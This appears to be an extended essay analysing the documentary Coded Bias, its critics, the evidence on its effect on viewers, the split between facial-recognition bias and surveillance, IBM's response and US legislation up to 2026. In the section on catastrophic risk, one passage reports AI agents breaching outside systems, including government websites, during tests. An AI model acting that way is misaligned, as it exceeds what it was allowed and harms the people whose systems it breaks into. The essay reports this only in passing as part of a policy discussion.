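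The discussion guide credits the figure to Big Brother Watch, the group Kantayya filmed campaigning against the cameras, and describes it as "inaccurate results more than 90 percent of the time". That wording is no clearer than Fink's, and the guide gives no count of alerts or people scanned that a teacher could use to check it. The guide dates the group's report to May 2020 but links to a file from May 2018 with a different title. The figure therefore probably describes early trials, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the current error rate.

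The figure is also poor evidence for the guide's suggestion that a wrongful arrest in Detroit was not unusual. Police in Detroit had a surveillance photo of a suspect, and a search with such a photo often returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores are. As Grother explains, if the real suspect isn't in the database, this kind of search produces a false alarm every time. A reviewer then has to reject all the candidates. How often that ends in a wrongful arrest depends heavily on the reviewer and the other evidence, which a statistic about street cameras in Britain doesn't measure. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

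### What viewers learn

Defenders of the film can reply that an introduction doesn't need all this. Solomons thought its breadth suited an introduction better than a deeper analysis would, and Massanari, despite her objections, called it "perfect for introducing the general public" to the subject. If they are right, the film should be judged by whether it helps viewers understand something they didn't before. That standard is reasonable, but there is very little evidence on whether the film meets it.

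The most direct evidence of the film's effect on viewers is a 2022 thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, *Algorithmic Injustice or Acceptable Imperilment*. It draws on an analysis of the film and interviews with people who had seen it and people who had not. Viewers reported that their view of algorithmic bias had changed, and how it changed depended partly on their background and prior knowledge. Some connected the film with things they already knew, and some became critical of it. The thesis concludes that the film raises awareness to some extent, "at least temporarily".

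The hedge is sensible because the abstract gives no number of interviewees and mentions no follow-up, so the thesis is not evidence that the change lasted. The changes were also self-reported. Talking to non-viewers helps a little, but people who choose to watch a documentary about algorithms may already have been more interested in the subject. Greater awareness also doesn't require accurate understanding. A viewer could become much more worried about face recognition and still mistakenly believe that the London cameras flag nine out of ten passers-by.

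A stronger study would test people before the film, soon afterwards and again some months later, ideally with a comparison group who watched something else. No published study seems to have done this for *Coded Bias*. *We Are AI* (2025) reports surveys taken before and after a public course on responsible AI, in which participants rated their own understanding out of ten. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in the summer 2023 class and from 4.19 to 5.89 in the autumn class. These results are limited because only 30 people completed both surveys and they were grading themselves. Most of them still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate at the end of the course, so it would be surprising if a 90-minute film did much better on its own.

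Teachers can pair the film with the discussion guide, which has 21 questions and a long background section that fills some of the gaps critics noticed. The guide distinguishes identifying a person from verifying that someone is who they claim to be, and warns that people also use "facial recognition" loosely to include guessing age, gender or emotions.

It also explains clearly how an algorithm can be biased without any data on race. An American healthcare company wanted to predict which patients would need the most care, and used their likely medical spending as a measure of how sick they were. Black patients had historically spent less, partly because fewer had insurance, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A student who follows this example learns something about how bias works, as well as that it exists.

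Educators appear to find the film useful. American University Library recommends it to students as still relevant, although it predates ChatGPT, and a University of Wisconsin library record lists reviews in Educational Media Reviews Online and Films for the Feminist Classroom. These sources reflect what teachers and librarians think of the film but don't measure what students remember.

An undergraduate-style course called "AI, Ethics, & Society" used the film in autumn 2024, with questions partly adapted from the guide. One question in the guide is which examples of AI viewers heard discussed in the film. CSCI 174's *Lecture Discussion Questions* (2024) adds "and how did they work?" to the same question.

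## Whether the film makes too much of bias: the debate in AI ethics and policy

Several critics accept that algorithmic bias is real but think Kantayya built her film around the wrong harm. Their objections are easier to judge if we separate three claims that people make in the film. The first is that inaccurate systems harm some groups more than others. The second is that accurate systems can also harm people, for instance by making them easy to track. The third and broadest is that the real problem is power, because a few companies and agencies control these systems and everyone else has to live with the results.

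The claims require different remedies. Better training data and independent testing could reduce unequal error rates, but they wouldn't help somebody who doesn't want the police to track her at all. Laws can limit tracking but leave the same companies in charge.

### What the film claims

Kantayya includes all three. Buolamwini's work on gender classifiers supports the claim about unequal errors, as does a news clip about software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The clip reports a study by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the software wrongly gave black people high risk scores and was more likely to wrongly give white people low ones.

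Buolamwini also says in the film that accuracy draws attention "but we can't forget about abuse". Even if a system classified her perfectly, she adds, "that just enables surveillance". This supports Girish's reading that flawless software would still be dangerous. Kendall reports in *Now Streaming* that Buolamwini repeated the point at the Sundance premiere, telling the audience that how people use these systems matters as much as whether they work, and that "Should this exist?" is a question to keep asking.

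The claim about power comes mostly from Cathy O'Neil and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. Tufekci argues that people should worry less about what AI will do on its own than about the question "What will the powerful do to us with the AI?"

One can judge how much of the film depends on inaccurate software by asking whether better software would have prevented the harm in each main story.

| Story in the film | Would more accurate software have prevented the harm? |
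|---|---|
| London police stop a 14-year-old after a false match | Yes |
| London police stop and fine a man who covered his face | No, he was avoiding the camera |
| Amazon's hiring tool favours men | Only if "accurate" means finding the best candidates |
| A Brooklyn landlord wants face scans at the door | No, the tenants objected to the tracking |
| Houston dismisses teachers over secret scores | Partly, but they also wanted an explanation |
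| A Facebook message raises election turnout | No, the message worked |

Some of the bias in the film comes from accurately reproducing unfair past decisions, so reproducing them more accurately would not remove it. Amazon's hiring tool, for example, would still favour men even if it perfectly predicted whom the company would have hired in the past. It might not if it perfectly predicted who would do the job well, but Amazon had no record of how the women it never hired would have done.

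The two London incidents show what the Little Village reviewer meant by saying that Kantayya conflates bias with spying. Kantayya presents them as examples of the same abuse, although better software would have spared the boy but not the man. The reviewer is right, but also calls the film's problems trivial next to the importance of its argument. That seems fair for a general audience. The conflation matters more to a legislator, who has to decide whether to require better cameras or ban them.

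### What IBM fixed

Buolamwini sent her *Gender Shades* results to the companies whose products she had tested. IBM invited her to its headquarters, reproduced the results and improved its gender classifier. In the film she shows an audience the new figures, with no errors on lighter-skinned women and fewer than before on darker-skinned women. People had often suggested that the software failed because her skin was so dark. She replies that the laws of physics hadn't changed, but IBM had made the problem a priority.

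Amazon reacted very differently to a later study by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, then an undergraduate. In the broadcast transcript, Buolamwini reads out an Amazon vice-president's claim that facial analysis and facial recognition are "completely different", then says the claim doesn't make sense. The vice-president was partly right, since classification and identification are separate tasks, but that doesn't excuse the errors the study found.

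McCaffrey calls the improvement at IBM a "pyrrhic victory" because it meant that more black people could end up in face-recognition databases. The World Socialist Web Site, which disagrees with him about nearly everything else, also says that Buolamwini helped developers improve tools that governments were using to violate people's rights.

McCaffrey has the mechanism wrong. Improving a gender classifier, as IBM did, doesn't add anyone to a database. People get into police databases because an agency has their photograph, for instance from a driving licence.

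His worry makes more sense if it is about face identification. Suppose police cameras scan a crowd that includes 100 people from one ethnic group who are on a police list and 10,000 from the same group who are not. The old software recognises 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 50 of the others. The new software recognises 95 and wrongly flags five. Innocent people face 45 fewer false alerts, and the police can find 35 more of the people they are looking for.

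Whether that is an improvement depends on who is on the list. The new software is better in both respects if they are violent fugitives, but if they are protesters, the police can pick out 35 more of them. The demonstrators in Hong Kong pointed lasers at the cameras to make the software fail. More police forces may also buy the system because it makes fewer errors, which could raise the total number of false alerts even though each camera produces fewer.

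Kantayya seems to have seen this problem. She follows the IBM scene with the South African conversation about identity papers and the control of movement, and then Buolamwini's line about perfect classification. Both challenge the idea that IBM solved the problem.

IBM later said it had come to the same view. In June 2020 it told Congress it would stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software, according to Meyer's *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (2020). Inquirer Technology's *IBM quits facial recognition, joins call for police reforms* (2020) notes that IBM had earlier tried to make its software more accurate. Now it was worried about how people could use the technology, a problem that better accuracy doesn't solve.

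In an interview with Brown, *‘Coded Bias’ connects A.I. to racism*, Kantayya called IBM's promise on facial recognition a win and described it as a promise not to research, deploy or sell the technology at all. In fact, the promise covered only "general purpose" facial recognition. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that three years later IBM signed a contract with Britain's Home Office to develop a national biometrics database. So IBM reduced one harm by improving its classifier, but its promise was poor protection against surveillance.

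### Capitalism, class and war

Vice warmly recommended the film but wanted a more radical conclusion. Vice described algorithmic bias as "computationally-imposed ideology", a way for powerful people to enforce old prejudices and blame the computer. If that is right, fixing individual programs does not address the cause, and people need to challenge the racist and capitalist institutions that built them. Massanari also thought the film lacked a "full-throated critique" of the economics behind technology platforms.

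The film contains more economics than this suggests. O'Neil describes working at a hedge fund and realising that the industry had built its risk models "explicitly to be wrong". The scholar Safiya Noble recalls lenders who picked out people likely to default on subprime mortgages and bet against them. She says the subprime crisis destroyed more black wealth than any other event in American history. O'Neil also argues that online advertisers compete for rich people's attention and leave poor people to payday lenders and for-profit colleges.

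Vice mentions that Google fired Timnit Gebru, who appears in the film, after she co-wrote a paper critical of large language models. The firing came too late for Kantayya to include, but Buolamwini says that big technology companies fund much of AI research, so researchers who embarrass them may lose opportunities.

The film never suggests that anyone other than private companies should own these systems. O'Neil asks "who owns the code", and then proposes a regulator. People who believe that regulators can restrain companies will find this sensible. Vice and Massanari mostly don't believe it, so an extra scene about mortgages would not have satisfied them.

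The World Socialist Web Site, the outlet of a socialist party, complains that nobody in the film mentions capitalism and that class comes up only occasionally, at the end of lists of identities. In its view, the interviewees blame unconscious prejudice for inequality when they should blame the profit system.

Counting words is a poor test here. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks makes an argument about class when she says in the film that the most invasive surveillance goes into "poor and working communities first" and spreads to others if it works there. One of the Brooklyn tenants asks why the landlord chose their mostly black and brown building and not the one in Lower Manhattan where people pay about $5,000 a month. That question is about both race and class, so it doesn't easily fit the complaint that the film puts one before the other.

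The site's criticism is stronger on war. Kantayya covers no drones, battlefield robots or Pentagon programmes, though military targeting would have been an obvious example of a system that can do more damage the better it works. She comes closest with the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who saw signs of an American nuclear attack in 1983 and decided not to report them. An automatic system would have retaliated. The site's reviewer overlooks this scene in saying that the film doesn't even mention military uses, but one Cold War story does little to answer the criticism.

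The site also claims that the film's message is that Congress should make surveillance legal by regulating it. This is a reasonable description of O'Neil's proposed regulator, which would approve some algorithms, but a bad one of the tenants' position, since they want a ban.

### A threat to everyone

McCaffrey, by contrast, thinks that AI dehumanises all people, and that by focusing on race and gender Kantayya misses the larger danger and puts off potential allies. His examples of such allies are conservatives whom social media companies have removed from their platforms, and Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman who at the hearing was alarmed by the FBI's use of face recognition.

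He is right that the film ignores people who have lost their accounts. But Kantayya did include Jordan and left his alarm unchallenged. Buolamwini says of her own organisation's cause, "Everybody is impacted."

Tufekci's main example, a 2010 Facebook experiment on 61 million people, also has nothing to do with race. Facebook showed some of them which of their friends had clicked a button to say they had voted. She says this sent 300,000 more people to the polls, three times the margin that decided the 2016 presidential election. The comparison is a bit loose. The extra voters were about 0.5% of the people in the experiment, and they would not all have lived in the decisive states or backed the same candidate. To swing an election, Facebook would have had to choose carefully who saw the message. Tufekci argues that it could do so without anyone outside the company knowing.

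Eubanks gives the best reply to McCaffrey. She observes that institutions try out surveillance on people with little power and then extend it. If she is right, paying attention to those people helps protect everybody. The film doesn't demonstrate this pattern, but the Brooklyn case fits it.

Evidence of bias was also politically useful. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's software and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, 11 of them people of colour, with police mug shots. Members of Congress then wrote to Amazon. In the film, a newsreader says Oakland banned police use of face recognition because it discriminates against minorities. White residents who dislike surveillance benefit from that ban as much as anyone.

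An argument for a ban that rests only on unequal error rates gets weaker as the software improves. Campaigners who want a lasting ban need to argue against accurate face recognition as well, as Buolamwini does. The film would have been stronger with more time on this argument.

### The welcome from scholars and policy groups

Scholars were less worried about the emphasis on bias. Renee Shelby reviewed the film for the Society for Social Studies of Science, whose members study how science and society affect each other (*Documentary Review*, 2021). She said they already knew that computing has racial, gender and class politics, but she thought the film advanced some of the field's main concerns and recommended it for teaching.

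Shelby read *Coded Bias* mainly as a film about power. She emphasized the imbalance between people who own the code and people who don't, and the film led her to ask whether certain technologies should exist at all. Massanari, also an academic, found the film's critique too weak. They disagree more about how far an introductory film needs to go than about what this one contains.

Policy organisations mostly showed their approval by discussing, screening or recommending the film. Stanford HAI invited Kantayya to a panel in September 2020 with its co-director Fei-Fei Li, an expert in computer vision. European Digital Rights arranged an online screening in March 2021, and Pelican Crossing's *Dystopian non-fiction* (2021), a column by someone who watched it there, argued that the film deserved as much attention as *The Social Dilemma*, a better-known documentary about social media. The Center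 for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI, lists the film among the resources for its podcast episode *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*. A screening or a recommendation is a fairly weak endorsement, since organisers often choose a film partly to prompt debate.

### Congress, and what the film changed

Vice found the ending in Congress "anticlimactic" because members have a long record of scolding technology executives and then doing little. Massanari wrote that Congress has "neither the expertise nor the political will" to solve the problem, and that viewers leave with few ideas about what else to do.

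After the hearing, Kantayya shows the city bans, and then the Brooklyn tenants learning that their landlord has withdrawn his application. This gives viewers at least two ideas for action, local bans and organising with their neighbours. Vice found the bans the most hopeful part of the film. But one of the tenants points out that the landlord could try again, and wants a state ban and then a federal one, which brings the film back to legislation.

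Kantayya agrees with Massanari about expertise. She complained to Brown that legislators "don't even understand how Twitter or Facebook works". But she began her answer with "Laws" when Stanford HAI asked her how to correct the imbalance of power.

Congress has not passed the law that the film's campaigners wanted. Democrats introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 June 2020. It would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and denied certain grants to police forces without a similar ban, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020). The bill did not advance, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 (Biometric Update, *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*) and again in March 2023 (Office of Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal,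 Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*, 2023).

They introduced it again in September 2026. The new version covers voices and gait as well as faces, and would let people sue over unlawful use of their data. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) adds that the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on face recognition, so the rules vary between agencies, states and cities.

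The bill's supporters still combine the arguments in the film. Representative Rashida Tlaib called the technology racist because it misidentifies people, while Senator Edward Markey called it a tool of authoritarianism. All the sponsors IANS names are Democrats. Jordan's alarm in 2019 has not led Republicans to sponsor this bill. McCaffrey might have predicted this, though the parties have many other reasons for not cooperating.

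Meanwhile, government use has grown. A separate bill from February 2026 would ban two immigration agencies, ICE and CBP, from acquiring or using face recognition (Office of Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). In June, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported on federal plans to give local police the technology that immigration agents use.

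Massanari's pessimism about Congress has held up well, and it applies to other AI laws too. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump instead. But IBM's return to biometrics shows the risk of relying on voluntary promises, and neither Massanari nor Vice offers a substitute for law that has worked better.

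The film deserves neither blame for this failure nor credit for the earlier successes. Buolamwini published *Gender Shades* in 2018 and testified in May 2019. The city bans appear in the film, so they can't have resulted from it. IBM's letter and the first moratorium bill both date from June 2020, when *Coded Bias* had played only at festivals.

That month Amazon also announced a one-year pause on police use of its software, and Microsoft stopped selling its own to police. Kantayya told Stanford HAI that the companies' decisions came about because of research by Buolamwini, Gebru, Raji and others, and because of the street protests. She did not mention her film. She had told Brown that she hoped it would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. Any such effect on public awareness came later and is much harder to measure.

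### Catastrophic risk and the documentaries of 2026

People who work mainly on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill or disempower much of humanity, do not seem to have published any response to *Coded Bias*. This is slightly surprising, because the film contradicts them. The data journalist Meredith Broussard calls the idea of robots taking over "totally imaginary", and Tufekci sets aside what AI might do on its own. The Petrov story is closer to concerns about catastrophic risk, since it is about the danger of removing human judgement from a decision that could kill millions.

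The Center for Humane Technology is the closest to an exception. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) reports that the center received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for policy work and coordinating messages among people worried about existential risk. Still, including a film in a podcast's viewing list is not the same as arguing about which harms matter most.

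Tufekci's contrast is less convincing than it was in 2020. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 AI companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Powerful companies built and tested those agents, so her question about power still applies, but what AI systems do without being told to now needs attention too.

Two documentaries that premiered at Sundance in January 2026 take opposite sides on this. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) compares them but does not discuss *Coded Bias*. Bender, a linguist, appears in both films.

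In *The AI Doc*, the co-director Daniel Roher is expecting his first child and is anxious about AI. He interviews people who fear extinction, then optimists, and eventually the heads of AI companies. Muldowney and Bender think he doesn't check wild claims from either camp, such as that AI can uncover "the patterns of the entire universe". They also complain that he confuses existing products with technology his interviewees have so far only imagined.

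They much prefer Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*. Veatch began the film after an OpenAI video generator gave her racist and sexist results and the company showed little interest. Her research led her to the links between early statistics and eugenics, and to the environmental damage and exploitative labour behind AI. Like Kantayya, she moves from biased software to the people who profit from it. PBS lists the film's television premiere as 14 September 2026, in the same series that broadcast *Coded Bias*.

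People who worry about extinction judged Roher's film very differently. Bensinger and Beckeck, in *"The AI Doc" is coming out March 26*, called it excellent and an extremely valuable way to alert the public and policymakers to AI risk. Veatch includes AI safety figures in her history of eugenics. Goldsmiths' *AI’s deep political project revealed in new documentary* says her film places "AI safety gurus" in the same lineage as Silicon Valley founders and their billionaire funders.
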